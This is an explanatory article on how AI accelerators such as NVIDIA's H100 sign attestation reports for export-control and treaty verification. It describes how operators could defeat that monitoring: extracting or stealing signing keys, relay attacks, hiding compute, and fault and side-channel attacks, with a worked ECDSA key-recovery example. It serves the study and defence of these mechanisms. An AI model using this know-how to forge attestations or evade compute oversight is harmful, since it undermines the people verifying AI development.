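# Protecting the signing keys of AI accelerators: resistance to key extraction and multi-party verification

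## What an attestation signature proves, and who might want the key

AI accelerators are specialised chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), that companies use to train and run large AI models. Many recent accelerators can identify themselves to someone far away. Each of these chips holds a secret number, its private key, and uses it to sign a short report on which chip it is and what firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip) it has loaded. The signed report is called an attestation. The verifier is whoever checks the attestation, and the operator is whoever has the chip in their building.

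Attestation developed in cloud computing. A company that rents a server wants evidence that the server runs its software unaltered and that the cloud provider's staff cannot read its data. Processor makers therefore offer trusted execution environments (TEEs), which are protected areas of a processor that shield code and data from the machine's owner and can attest to what they run. AI governance would put the same signatures to a harder use. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed on-chip mechanisms that would help enforce export controls in the near term and international agreements on AI training later. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that sign a count of the computation they have done, and chips that sign timed replies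 from which a regulator can estimate the chip's location. Neither scheme is worth much if somebody else has the key, because that person could forge the signatures.

### Keys, hashes, signatures and certificates

A signature scheme uses a key pair, two mathematically linked numbers. The holder keeps the private key secret and can share the public key freely, since nobody knows a practical way to compute the private key from it. To sign a message, the holder combines it with the private key to produce a third number, the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, and changing even one character of the message makes the check fail. A successful check shows only that the signer had the private key, so anyone with a copy of that key can produce equally valid signatures.

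A hash is a short fingerprint, often 256 bits long, that a public formula computes from a file of any size. With a good formula, nobody can find two files that share a fingerprint, so a hash can identify a whole program. Chips use hashes to record their own state. At start-up, each stage of the software hashes the next stage before handing over control, and the chip uses the result to update a register: new value = H(old value, H(next stage)), where H is the hash formula. The final value depends on every stage and on their order. Engineers call such values measurements.

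A public key doesn't identify its owner, so a certificate provides a signed statement that the key belongs to a particular chip or company. Certificates form a chain in which the manufacturer's root key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, which signs one for the device identity key. This private key is unique to one chip, and trust in the chip's reports starts from it. In many designs, the device identity key also certifies an attestation key, which does the everyday signing. Without this chain, as Gloria Z (2026) writes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, "all we know is that some key signed the hash". To check the chain, the verifier needs to know only the root's public key in advance.

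### One exchange, step by step

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, published a general architecture for remote attestation in 2023. In the variant of IETF's *RFC 9334* that relies on random numbers, an exchange with an accelerator runs roughly like this:

1. The verifier picks a fresh, unpredictable number, called a nonce, and sends it to the chip.
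2. The chip puts the nonce and its measurements into a report R.
3. The chip computes the signature s = Sign(k, H(R)) with its private attestation key k, and sends back R, s and its certificates.
4. The verifier checks that R contains the nonce it sent, and that s fits R under the public key in the chip's certificate.
5. The verifier follows the certificates up to the manufacturer's root key and checks that nobody has revoked any of them.
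6. The verifier compares the measurements with its reference values, the hashes of the firmware it is willing to accept.

The nonce stops the operator from replaying an old report from before some change to the machine. The IETF points out that it shows only that the chip signed after the verifier chose the nonce, and that the values in the report may be much older. For example, a chip can measure its firmware at start-up and sign the result weeks later. The nonce also has to come from outside the device. Sardar (2026), in *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS*, a working draft for the IETF's attestation group, warns that a device that picks its own nonce can prepare flattering reports in advance.

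If all the checks succeed, the verifier has learned only that someone able to use a certified private key signed these particular values after a certain moment. To conclude that a particular chip is running approved firmware, the verifier must also make three assumptions, each of which can fail while the other two hold: that only the chip has the key, that it measured itself correctly and completely, and that the machine that signed is the one the verifier was asking about.

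### A copied key, a false measurement, a borrowed report

In 2008, Parno's *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform* described an attack using a key extracted from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip in ordinary PCs whose makers promised protection only against software attacks. An attacker with physical access to a TPM can extract its private key and give it to malware, along with the TPM's certificate and a list of the hashes a verifier hopes to see. The malware can then imitate the TPM perfectly, even without a network connection. The attacker can put any measurements in the report, and the verifier cannot tell from the report that they are false.

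An attacker can leave the key in the chip and falsify the measurement it signs, for example by tampering with the meter that counts computation, an attack listed by O'Gara and colleagues. Often the attacker doesn't need to tamper with anything, because the measurement is incomplete. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI service by the security firm Trail of Bits, which heavily emphasized incomplete measurements as a source of vulnerabilities. A feature flag or an environment variable can change what a program does without changing its hash. A measurement taken at launch also doesn't cover what happens to the system afterwards.

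An accurate report can also omit undeclared work. An operator might run that work in a second protected virtual machine on the same hardware as the one that attests, and even careful protection of the signing key would not reveal it. Gloria Z gives a rough calculation for a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each doing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Hiding 1% of that capacity would provide 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, or 10<sup>24</sup> in 10<sup>7</sup> seconds (a little under four months). That total is the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation.

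In the remaining failure, the key is safe and the measurement is true, but both belong to another machine. Parno called this the cuckoo attack. Malware on the computer being checked forwards the verifier's messages to a second computer, whose genuine TPM answers them correctly. The nonce doesn't prevent this, because the malware forwards it too. The attack works because the manufacturer's certificate guarantees only that the key belongs to "some TPM, not a specific TPM". Later writers mostly call it a relay attack. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), a scheme for showing that a machine is in a particular provider's data centre, treats it as the main threat and assumes an attacker who controls the host software but cannot touch the hardware. The same problem arises in AI services that promise their users privacy. Users check both the service's identity and the attestation, but *Session Attestation for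 Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) points out that both can be valid and still belong to different endpoints.

Sardar distinguishes a replay, which reuses old evidence from the same device, from a relay, which presents fresh evidence from a different one. Better key storage prevents neither attack. Defenses against relays tie the evidence to one particular machine. In *PRA-TLS* (2026), one protected program encrypts the verifier's nonce with a key derived from the machine it runs on, and a second program, on the machine the verifier contacted, tries to decrypt it. If the request was forwarded to another machine, the two programs derive different keys and decryption fails. In Sakurai's *TEE Anchor* (2026), the owner of a group of servers signs a certificate for each processor's unique chip ID, and the verifier compares that ID with the one in the attestation.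 In tests on Intel hardware, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds.

Sakurai's remedy assumes that the owner is honest and guards the machines well, and it does not cover attackers with physical access to them. That assumption is reasonable for a bank choosing a cloud provider, but export control and treaty verification cannot rely on it.

### When the operator is the suspect

Most work on chip security has tried to protect a chip's user from other people. O'Gara and colleagues note that monitoring reverses this, because the users themselves may be the attackers. Mobile phones are one precedent, since the IETF already lists them among the devices whose own users must not be able to extract the attestation key. But the operator of an AI data centre is better equipped than a phone's owner, who has one phone and modest means. The operator has thousands of identical chips, its own engineers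 and unlimited time alone with the hardware, so it can ruin a few dozen chips while learning how to extract the keys from the rest.

Under export controls, the government that licensed the sale wants to know whether the chips are still where the buyer said they would be, but the buyer has the chips and may have moved them. Under a treaty on AI training, the inspected state, or a company on its soil, has them. Gloria Z contrasts the usual adversary in cloud computing, a provider tempted to cut corners commercially, with a nation-state that wants to train models in secret and may also have leverage over the hardware vendors. Locked cages and security cameras deter a rogue employee, but they are little use against a suspect who owns them.

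How hard the operator will try varies a great deal. O'Gara and colleagues use a scale from Aarne and colleagues, who wrote the CNAS report:

- In a *minimally adversarial* context, attackers spend little and are very anxious not to be found out.
- In a *covertly adversarial* context, they will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid getting caught.
- In an *openly adversarial* context, they will spend very large sums and do not mind discovery.

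Whether an attacker minds being discovered matters about as much as their budget. CNAS thinks tamper-evident chips, which show visible damage after anybody opens them, could be enough protection where inspectors can look at the hardware now and then. That makes sense against a covert attacker, who has to fear the next inspection, but an open attacker will already have the key by then and won't mind being discovered. Against an open attacker, the chip must either make extraction impossible in practice or destroy the key in response to tampering, and the verifier must be ready to revoke the key quickly.

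An adversary's position on the scale can change with what it stands to lose from discovery. A cloud company that hopes to keep buying chips legally has much to lose, so it is probably covert at worst. A smuggler who expects no further legal deliveries has less to lose. A state inside a treaty would presumably stay covert while it wanted the other parties to keep to the terms. It could turn open when it decided to leave, using keys it had extracted years before.

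The hardware on sale is weakest against physical attack, which is the threat that matters most in these settings. CNAS observed in 2024 that makers do not typically design commercial versions of these security features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to build adequate protection. In June 2026, Gloria Z still considered key extraction by tapping a machine's memory connections "relatively low-hanging fruit" for a party to a treaty.

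### What one stolen key is worth

The value of a device key depends heavily on what the verifier checks. Some verifiers check only that a report comes from a genuine chip of the right make, with the right firmware. The IETF describes policies of this kind, which treat all devices from one manufacturer alike, and warns against using them alone to decide which devices to let in, because a firm may want only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop of the same brand. An attacker who steals one key can impersonate any device that such a verifier would accept. Sardar describes "diversion" attacks on such verifiers, in which the attacker uses the attestation key of any one machine in the world to pose as a server at a provider that has lost no keys.

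A verifier that keeps track of chip identities is much harder to fool. The manufacturer's certificate ties the stolen key to one chip ID, and Sakurai notes that even forged reports are tied to that ID. A thief with the key for chip 501 can pose only as chip 501, but can load the key onto fifty machines that all answer as that chip. The exchange above would not catch this, because each report is valid on its own. The verifier has to compare reports and look for one identity that appears in two places or does more work than one chip can do. Some attestation schemes protect privacy by hiding the device's identity and proving only that it belongs to a large group, which makes duplicates harder to spot.

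Looking for duplicates does not stop the most obvious fraud. In an example from O'Gara and colleagues, the owner reads the key out of a chip and loads it onto another chip that can run the same protocol. The second chip stays in the permitted country and answers the regulator's location checks, while the first goes wherever the owner likes. The regulator finds no duplicate because only the second chip responds using that key.

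The cost per chip of this kind of fraud falls as the operator hides more chips. To hide n chips from a verifier that expects a separate answer from each, the operator must extract n keys, at a total cost of about F + nc, where F is the cost of developing the attack and c is the cost of repeating it. If F is $1 million and c is $500, hiding ten chips costs about $100,000 per chip, and hiding a thousand costs $1,500 per chip, well below the price of a data-centre accelerator. A security test that reports only the effort behind the first extraction therefore omits c, the number that matters most for a large operator.

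How long a stolen key stays useful also depends on which key it is. On the processors Sakurai discusses, attestation keys change with each update to the trusted firmware, so a stolen one may stop working after an update. In designs where the device identity key certifies the attestation key, a thief who has the identity key can certify a new attestation key whenever the old one expires.

A manufacturer's signing key is far more useful to a thief than the key of a single chip. Gloria Z explains that anyone who can certify keys can produce valid reports with arbitrary measurements and no physical chip. The thief generates a new key pair and signs a certificate for it, which creates an identity for an accelerator that doesn't exist. The thief can repeat this without limit, at almost no cost per identity. A verifier can't detect the fraud by checking reports for duplicate IDs, because each invented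 chip has its own. The verifier would need an independent record, such as a register of the chips the factory made, and even then the thief could issue a second certificate in the name of a registered chip.

An attacker may not need to steal the manufacturer's key to benefit from it. Factories certify keys in bulk, and where a chip generates its own key pair, only the public key is sent to the signing system. The public key isn't secret, but the IETF warns that the factory must still protect it in transit, or an attacker could insert their own public key and receive a genuine certificate for it. Where the factory generates private keys elsewhere and copies them onto the chips, a thief with access to that process could steal a whole batch.

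Recovery is also harder when the leaked key is higher in the certificate chain. If a device key leaks, the manufacturer can revoke one certificate, and verifiers stop trusting only that chip's reports. Revoking a higher key also invalidates the certificates of every uncompromised chip below it, and those chips all need new certificates before verifiers can trust their reports again.

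## How an NVIDIA data-centre GPU gets and uses its signing key

NVIDIA supplies most of the GPUs in large AI data centres. Its H100, part of the Hopper generation, was the first GPU sold with confidential computing, the industry's name for running work inside a TEE. NVIDIA has published white papers on Hopper and the next generation, Blackwell, but few detailed specifications. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest outside account. The researchers, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, intercepted the messages between NVIDIA's software and an H100 and compared them with NVIDIA's patents, so parts of their account are inference.

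### The key in the fuses

Each H100 leaves the factory with its own key pair. NVIDIA burns the private key, called the device identity key, into fuses, tiny elements on the chip that can change state only once, so the key stays the same for the chip's life. According to the company's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), NVIDIA keeps the public key and destroys all other copies of the private key during manufacture.

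If there are copies of the private keys to destroy, the keys presumably exist outside the chip for a while, so a thief inside the factory could steal a whole batch. Outsiders can't confirm that the copies are destroyed.

As Gu and colleagues understand the design, only one small processor inside the GPU can read the key after manufacture. The operator's software never handles it. However, the key is stored in fuses that keep their contents with the power off, so its safety also depends on how hard the fuses are to read directly.

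### Start-up and the security processors

Beside its thousands of arithmetic units, an H100 contains several small control processors. Three of them matter for attestation:

- The *Foundation Security Processor* (FSP) starts first, from code in read-only memory, and checks the firmware that comes next.
- The *GPU System Processor* (GSP) manages the GPU once it is running and agrees encryption keys with the driver, the NVIDIA software on the host computer that controls the GPU.
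- The *Secure Processor* (SEC2) sets up the protected region of GPU memory and checks incoming commands. It is also the processor that can read the device identity key, and it probably produces the attestation report.

The GPU checks each piece of firmware before running it, a process called secure boot. The Linux kernel developer documentation page *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the sequence. The FSP starts as soon as the GPU has power. The driver waits for it, then sends a message with the location of the next firmware image, a hash of that image, a public key and a signature. The FSP verifies the signature and starts the image, which then verifies and loads the GSP's main firmware. Some boards also have a separate security chip that checks the FSP's own firmware.

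Secure boot blocks firmware that NVIDIA did not sign, but it doesn't tell a remote verifier which signed version is running. An operator might prefer to run an old version with a known flaw. *Hopper Confidential Computing*, a joint talk by NVIDIA and Microsoft (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), lists the H100's ability to refuse firmware that NVIDIA has revoked. The verifier still needs measurements to find out which of the remaining versions a GPU has loaded.

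### A new attestation key for new firmware

The device identity key does not sign reports itself. At each full reset, the GPU derives a separate attestation key by mixing a secret from its fuses with measurements of specific firmware. NVIDIA has not published the formula, but the general form is

k = KDF(s, m)

where s is the fused secret, m is the measurements and KDF is a key derivation function, a public formula that turns secret input into a key. The calculation is deterministic. If the firmware stays the same, the GPU arrives at the same key after every reset and has no need to store it. If one of the measured pieces of firmware changes, m changes, and the formula gives an unrelated key. The device identity key then signs a certificate for the new attestation key.

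This limits the damage when an attacker steals an attestation key through a firmware bug. Suppose an operator uses a flaw in version 1 to read the key k₁. NVIDIA fixes the flaw in version 2, and a GPU with the update derives a new key, k₂, which the operator doesn't have. But k₁ can still sign reports, and its certificate still has a genuine signature. The operator can write version 2's measurements into a false report and sign it with k₁. To reject that report, the verifier needs information linking k₁ to version 1.

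NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* provides that information for another chip, the BlueField-3 network processor. One BlueField-3 certificate contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first changeable firmware, and another contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards. A verifier can compare these hashes with the report. Gu and colleagues mention only the public key when they describe the GPU's attestation certificate. If the certificate contains nothing about the firmware, a stolen attestation key could remain usable after the update that was supposed to replace it.

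### Five certificates

The verifier needs a chain of certificates from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root key. Gu and colleagues found five on the H100:

| Certificate | Key it certifies | Signer | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | NVIDIA's root key | Itself | Driver, but the verifier substitutes its own copy |
| Model | The key for a GPU model | Root key | Driver |
| Provisioner | The key that certifies individual GPUs | Model key | Driver |
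| Device identity | The device identity key of one GPU | Provisioner key | GPU |
| Attestation | The current attestation key | Device identity key | GPU |

The verifier gets the certificate chain from the driver, which the operator may control. Altering any certificate below the root would break the signature on it. But the root certificate is self-signed, so an operator who controls the driver could create a new root key and build a complete false chain beneath it. The verifier therefore ignores the driver's root certificate and uses a copy it already has.

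Sources disagree about where the device identity certificate comes from. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud said in 2023 that the driver builds it from a public key in a memory chip attached to the GPU, whereas Gu and colleagues retrieved it from the GPU. Nertney says a verifier can also download it from NVIDIA, using an identifier embedded in each chip. The source of the certificate makes little difference to security, because forging it would still require the provisioner's private key.

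The provisioner key is therefore one of the most valuable in the chain. NVIDIA describes a similar arrangement for the TPMs in its network switches, in which the company holds the product-level key at its headquarters and provisioning authorities at the manufacturing sites certify individual devices. If GPUs follow the same pattern, someone who stole one site's key could certify fake GPUs, and revoking that site's certificate would also disqualify every genuine GPU certified under it.

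The verifier also queries an NVIDIA online service to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. Each GPU has its own device identity certificate, so NVIDIA can revoke a single chip's certificate and a verifier can track individual GPUs.

### The encrypted session and the report

Before the GPU does any confidential work, the driver and the GSP open an encrypted session. They use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard that computer components use to identify themselves to each other and agree on keys. Through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, the two sides calculate a shared secret that an eavesdropper cannot learn by reading their messages, then derive 44 session keys from that secret. Six protect traffic with the GSP, six protect traffic to SEC2, and 32 protect bulk data transfers, with four for each of the eight copy engines (one per direction for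 ordinary programs and one per direction for the operating system's core).

A session key, unlike a signing key, cannot sign a report. A stolen session key exposes data or commands from one session, and the GPU erases the key at the next reset.

Gu and colleagues examined six routes that data takes between the processor and the GPU. The contents of most messages were encrypted, but some of the information that coordinates the messages was not. A hostile host could alter unprotected pointers on the command channel to reorder, repeat or drop commands. None of these findings involves the signing keys.

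Once the session is open, the verifier can send its nonce and request a report. The GPU returns 64 measurement records and details that identify its firmware and driver version, all signed with the attestation key. The report identifies the GPU but does not bind it to one virtual machine. This gap matters for the memory attacks of 2025 and 2026.

A customer can check the report with software on its own machine or send it to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service. Nertney explains that the service checks the nonce, certificates, signature and measurements, then returns a signed result. A customer who uses the service also relies on the key that signs these results. A thief who copied that key could forge a passing result for any GPU without physical access to a chip. NVIDIA limits this risk with certificates that expire after 24 hours.

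### What the verifier compares

NVIDIA publishes its reference values in signed files called Reference Integrity Manifests. The verifier reads the version details in the report, downloads one file for the driver and another for the GPU's built-in start-up firmware, and checks NVIDIA's signature on each. It then compares every measurement with the allowed values in the files.

Besides firmware, the GPU measures fuses that control debugging and security features, the state of the firewalls around GPU memory, and settings that change while the GPU runs, according to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud. If an operator re-enabled a debugging port, for example, the measurement should change.

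The "driver" measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU. NVIDIA's attestation does not check the driver itself, which runs on the main processor, so a customer has to verify the driver through the processor's own attestation. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* explained what the measurements cover after a user reported changing the driver's code, loading the altered version and still passing the check.

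The same gap would affect AI governance. If a regulator put a meter that counts computation in the driver, an operator could alter the meter and the GPU would still send a valid report with approved measurements. The meter would have to run in firmware that the GPU measures, or the regulator would have to attest the main processor as well.

### When a repair looks like tampering

Strict comparison can also reject machines that nobody has tampered with. Hopper GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor. NVIDIA introduced a repair for some GPUs with faulty memory, which runs during the tests done before a customer would return the GPU. The repair programs fuses to switch off the bad memory channels permanently, and the customer then keeps the GPU, which works normally.

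The repair changes the hardware state that the GPU measures. An NVIDIA advisory listed five driver versions, from 550.54.14 to 550.113, that might cause repaired GPUs to fail attestation. The keys were genuine and nobody had tampered with the chips, but the measurements did not match the accepted values. NVIDIA said the failures were not a security vulnerability and told customers to upgrade to version 550.127.05 or later.

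For a cloud customer, this probably meant some lost time and a worrying error message, but it would be more serious for a treaty inspector. Suppose the inspector monitors 10,000 GPUs, of which 1% have repaired memory, and the operator has tampered with five others in ways that alter their measurements. The inspector sees 105 failures. Rejecting them all would accuse the operator over 100 chips it hadn't tampered with, but accepting memory repair as an explanation would give the operator a ready excuse for the other five.

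After the driver upgrade, repaired GPUs should pass. But the inspector still depends on NVIDIA to decide which changes are harmless and to publish new values promptly. Recording each chip's measurements at delivery and treating any later change as suspicious wouldn't work, because these repairs can change the measurements years after the sale.

NVIDIA's attestation service allows exceptions. Nertney describes a policy step that lets the verifier accept a GPU when some measurements do not match but the verifier knows why. This is sensible when the verifier owns the machine, but if the operator is the suspect, each exception needs evidence from someone other than the operator.

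### Which physical attacks NVIDIA plans for

In the 2025 edition of the company's white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, list the attacks that confidential computing should resist:

- software attacks
- basic physical attacks
- attempts to roll software back to an older version
- cryptographic attacks
- attempts to roll back or replay data

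They exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service, such as cutting the power.

One basic attack uses an interposer, a device that sits between two components and records the signals that pass between them. NVIDIA says it aims to prevent an interposer on the connection to the GPU, or on the computer's main memory, from revealing code or data. NVIDIA's encryption protects the connection, but protecting the main memory depends on memory encryption from the processor's maker, usually Intel or AMD.

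The memory inside the GPU package is not encrypted. Nertney says that NVIDIA considers it safe from common tools such as interposers because its connections are inside the package. An attacker would have to open the package and probe those tiny connections. Gu and colleagues list this among the excluded attacks and describe it as technically difficult and likely to ruin the chip. That is reassuring for a customer who fears a dishonest technician, but much less so for a regulator whose suspect can accept losing some chips.

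Some of NVIDIA's defences would make key extraction harder. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list countermeasures against fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip, for instance with a brief voltage change, to make it skip a check. NVIDIA also disables JTAG, a standard debugging connection, while the GPU is in confidential mode. But the operator can turn that mode off, and the identity key stays in the fuses. The lasting protection is the restriction that lets only SEC2 read the key, and NVIDIA does not publicly promise that it would withstand a well-equipped laboratory.

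### What outsiders cannot inspect

Most of the GPU's firmware is closed. NVIDIA has published the source code of the driver's core and of some attestation tools, which let Gu and colleagues follow the start-up process from outside, but they could not observe what the security processors do internally. Even basic facts remain uncertain, such as which processor handles attestation. According to the 2023 talk, it is the FSP, while NVIDIA's patents give that job to SEC2. Gu and colleagues argue that this makes no difference to security because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. That is fair for attacks from the host, but how well the key would resist physical probing depends partly on which circuit handles it.

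The team also tested the firewall that hides the GPU's control registers (small storage locations that hold its settings) from the host. They read all of the roughly 4.2 million positions in the main register area of an H100. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. The public documentation does not describe the function of all these registers, and the team asked NVIDIA to explain why they need to stay visible.

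Outsiders also depend on NVIDIA for the reference values. The forum user who altered the driver asked whether there was a way to reproduce the measurements without querying the GPU, but the reply did not address this. Intel offers a verifier that runs on the customer's own systems, but it still gets its reference values and revocation information from NVIDIA. A government that doubted NVIDIA could check the signatures and hashes itself, but it would have to trust NVIDIA about what the approved firmware does.

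### Blackwell, Rubin and the missing attack

The basic key design seems to have carried over to Blackwell. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the fused key and secure boot for Hopper and Blackwell together. The Linux kernel documentation gives a single start-up sequence for both and states that SEC2 plays no part in it. But Gu and colleagues found signs in NVIDIA's driver that SEC2 can also start the GSP on Blackwell. They think NVIDIA is gradually moving security work to SEC2.

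Blackwell's clearest changes from Hopper affect how it transfers data and do not make the identity key harder to extract. Blackwell can encrypt traffic between GPUs, which Hopper leaves unencrypted when eight GPUs work together in one protected virtual machine. With a compatible CPU and software, Blackwell can also exchange data with protected memory directly instead of through a shared buffer.

Less is public about Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises attestation rooted in hardware, which would be true of either the old key design or a new one.

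Larger systems also contain more keys to protect. In the switch system of a GB200, a rack-sized Blackwell computer, identity keys are kept in external security chips, built-in security processors or TPMs, depending on the component, according to NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View*. Someone who wants to falsify a report about the whole system can look for the weakest of these.

There is no well-known published case of anyone extracting an NVIDIA GPU's own identity key. Gu and colleagues review attacks on NVIDIA GPUs, including electromagnetic eavesdropping, leaks through shared caches, failures to isolate users of the same GPU, and code injection, but none that stole this key. Their review is short and would not cover unpublished extractions.

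The lack of a publicly known key extraction is weak evidence that the key is safe. GPU attestation is only a few years old, and its closed firmware is slow to study. Academic teams seldom have many data-centre GPUs to destroy, and a state that extracted a key would have good reason to keep quiet about it. Most attackers so far have had little use for the key, because cloud customers' data is worth more to them than a false report about a chip. Operators would have a much stronger reason to extract the key if export controls or a treaty relied on attestation reports.

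## How well chips keep a stored secret: the RP2350 challenge and the EUCLEAK flaw

NVIDIA's GPUs are hard for outsiders to study, but researchers have published working attacks on two cheaper kinds of chip. One is the RP2350, a microcontroller (a small computer on a single chip) that Raspberry Pi sells for about a dollar. In 2024 the company offered a prize to anyone who could read a secret out of it. The other is a family of secure elements, chips built to protect keys, from the German manufacturer Infineon. These chips had gone through about 80 high-level security evaluations before a researcher showed that they leaked their signing keys.

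### Where a chip can store a key

A device identity key must persist when the power is off, which limits where designers can store it. One option is fuses, as in the H100. Programming a traditional fuse changes its physical structure, so someone who strips away the chip's layers may be able to see which fuses have changed.

An antifuse, by contrast, starts as an insulator, and programming it breaks down a very thin insulating layer so that current can pass. Raspberry Pi's *Understanding RP2350's security features* (2025) describes antifuses as resistant to optical and scanning electron microscopes. Antifuses are also cheap, because they need no extra manufacturing steps. Chip companies have marketed them for years as "high security" memory, a claim that Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025) call untrue in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*.

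Flash memory stores bits as trapped electric charge. A chip can rewrite it, so the maker can replace a key after the sale. But flash is difficult to build on the most advanced manufacturing processes, so large processors often use a separate flash chip, which an attacker can remove or swap. Designers can encrypt a key before storing it there, but the processor must then keep the decryption key somewhere safe, usually in fuses or antifuses.

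A secure element puts the key in a chip of its own, with its own processor for signing. Bank cards, passports and many TPMs use them. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, explains that their makers keep them simple on purpose, because a simple chip is easier to check. Most smart-card chips still use a 40-nanometre process, several generations behind the processes for AI accelerators. (Designers can also derive a key from random variations in the chip itself, or add an enclosure that destroys the key when somebody opens it.)

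### Four ways for a key to escape

| Escape route | What the attacker uses | Usual defences |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reading | Laboratory equipment that images the stored bits | Encrypted storage, and a mesh of fine wires that detects cutting or drilling |
| Leakage while signing | Measurements of time, power use or radio emissions | Arithmetic that always takes the same time, and masking with random numbers |
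| Induced faults | A brief disturbance from voltage, a magnetic pulse or a laser | Voltage and light sensors, repeated checks, duplicate copies of settings |
| Weak key generation | Often just the public key | A tested source of randomness, and outside review of how the chip picks keys |

Engineers call this kind of leakage a side channel. Many chips, including the H100, also have an interface that signs with the key but never exports it. Software can't get a copy of the key through this interface, but all four routes bypass it.

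Weak key generation gives an attacker the easiest route, because they may never need to touch the device. The ROCA attack of 2017 exploited an Infineon library that chose the prime numbers for RSA keys (an older type of signature key) from too small a set. For many of those keys, anyone with enough computing time could calculate the private key from the public one. Secure storage could not prevent this, because the keys were already weak when the chips stored them.

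### Why guarding storage is not enough

Even a strong key in perfect storage can escape when the chip uses it. The Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), one of the most common signature schemes, requires a fresh random number for every signature. In the usual notation, k is this one-time number and d is the private key. The chip first computes a number r from k, and then computes

s = (h + r d) / k mod n

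where h is the hash of the message, n is a fixed public number and "mod n" means arithmetic that wraps around at n. The signature is the pair (r, s). An observer knows h, r, s and n, but has one equation with two unknowns, d and k. Anyone who learns k can rearrange the equation:

d = (s k − h) / r mod n

For example, take n = 101, h = 11, r = 7, d = 30 and k = 13. The chip computes s = (11 + 7 × 30) / 13 = 221 / 13 = 17. Someone who sees the signature and learns that k was 13 can compute (17 × 13 − 11) / 7 = 210 / 7 = 30, the private key. Real chips use numbers hundreds of bits long, but a computer can do the calculation just as easily.

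Anyone who learns k for a single signature can therefore compute the private key, which is the same for every signature. Repeating k also exposes the key. If a faulty random number generator produces the same k for two messages, an observer can subtract one equation from the other to cancel the private key, leaving k = (h₁ − h₂) / (s₁ − s₂) mod n. Roche notes that even a small number of bits of k, leaked over several signatures, are enough to recover the private key.

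The chip never stores k permanently, so fuses and locks can't protect it, and the protection has to come from how the chip does the arithmetic. Constant-time code performs the same steps whatever the value of k, so an attacker can't learn k from how long the code runs. Masking combines the secret with a random number before the calculation and removes that number afterwards, so the signals an attacker measures depend on a scrambled value.

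### A prize for reading one secret

Raspberry Pi launched the RP2350 in August 2024 with more protection than most chips at its price. Like the H100, it uses secure boot. It has 8 kilobytes of antifuse memory, divided into pages that software can lock. Four detectors detect sudden disturbances in the supply voltage or clock, and a small extra processor checks that security code runs in order, without skipping steps. The chip stores several copies of each of its most important settings and determines the setting's value by a vote among the copies.

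Raspberry Pi hid a 128-bit secret in the RP2350's antifuse memory, behind secure boot and a read lock, and offered $10,000 to the first person to recover it within a month. According to the company's *Security through transparency*, it wanted to find weaknesses before customers built the chip into secure products. Nobody succeeded in the first month, so the company extended the deadline to the end of the year and doubled the prize. It received four valid entries and paid $20,000 for each. Hextree, a security firm that helped run the contest, found a fifth attack.

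| Finder | Method | What went wrong | Later revision (A4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Interrupted power to the memory | The chip misread its security settings and enabled debugging | Fixed in circuitry |
| Marius Muench | Disturbed the supply voltage | The chip skipped an instruction and ran unsigned code | Fixed in start-up code |
| Kévin Courdesses | Laser pulse | The signature check examined the wrong data | Fixed in start-up code |
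| Hextree | Electromagnetic pulses | The chip failed to lock part of its memory | Fixed in start-up code |
| IOActive, a security firm | Focused ion beam | The stored bits showed up in an image | Not fixed |

All five attacks need physical access to the chip, which would reassure most of Raspberry Pi's customers but is no obstacle for an operator.

Muench, Cullen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Security through Transparency* that four of the five methods induced faults, even though the designers had expected faults and added countermeasures. Cullen's attack exploited one of these countermeasures. To detect power failures, the RP2350 read a known test pattern next to its critical settings. After a fault, the memory could keep returning the test pattern instead of the real settings, and that pattern happened to be a valid configuration with debugging switched on. The same fault might have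 been harmless if the pattern had meant "keep everything locked".

Muench found that the designers had hardened the code that accepted a restart command, but the function carrying out the restart did not recheck its inputs. Designers should therefore repeat a critical check where the chip acts on the result.

The detectors also worked less well than Raspberry Pi had hoped. Hextree found that at their highest setting they caught many voltage disturbances but missed enough to leave attacks feasible. Laser and magnetic pulses can affect a small area without triggering the detectors. The designers had added random delays to make faults harder to time, but in practice the delays could make timing easier, and Raspberry Pi now advises customers not to use them.

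Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the equipment cost at well under $1,000 for a supply-voltage attack and under €1,000 for Courdesses's home-built laser system. Expertise was the larger barrier, since Muench described a project of several months with many dead ends. Raspberry Pi said afterwards that it had overestimated both its detectors and the cost of laser attacks.

### Seeing the bits directly

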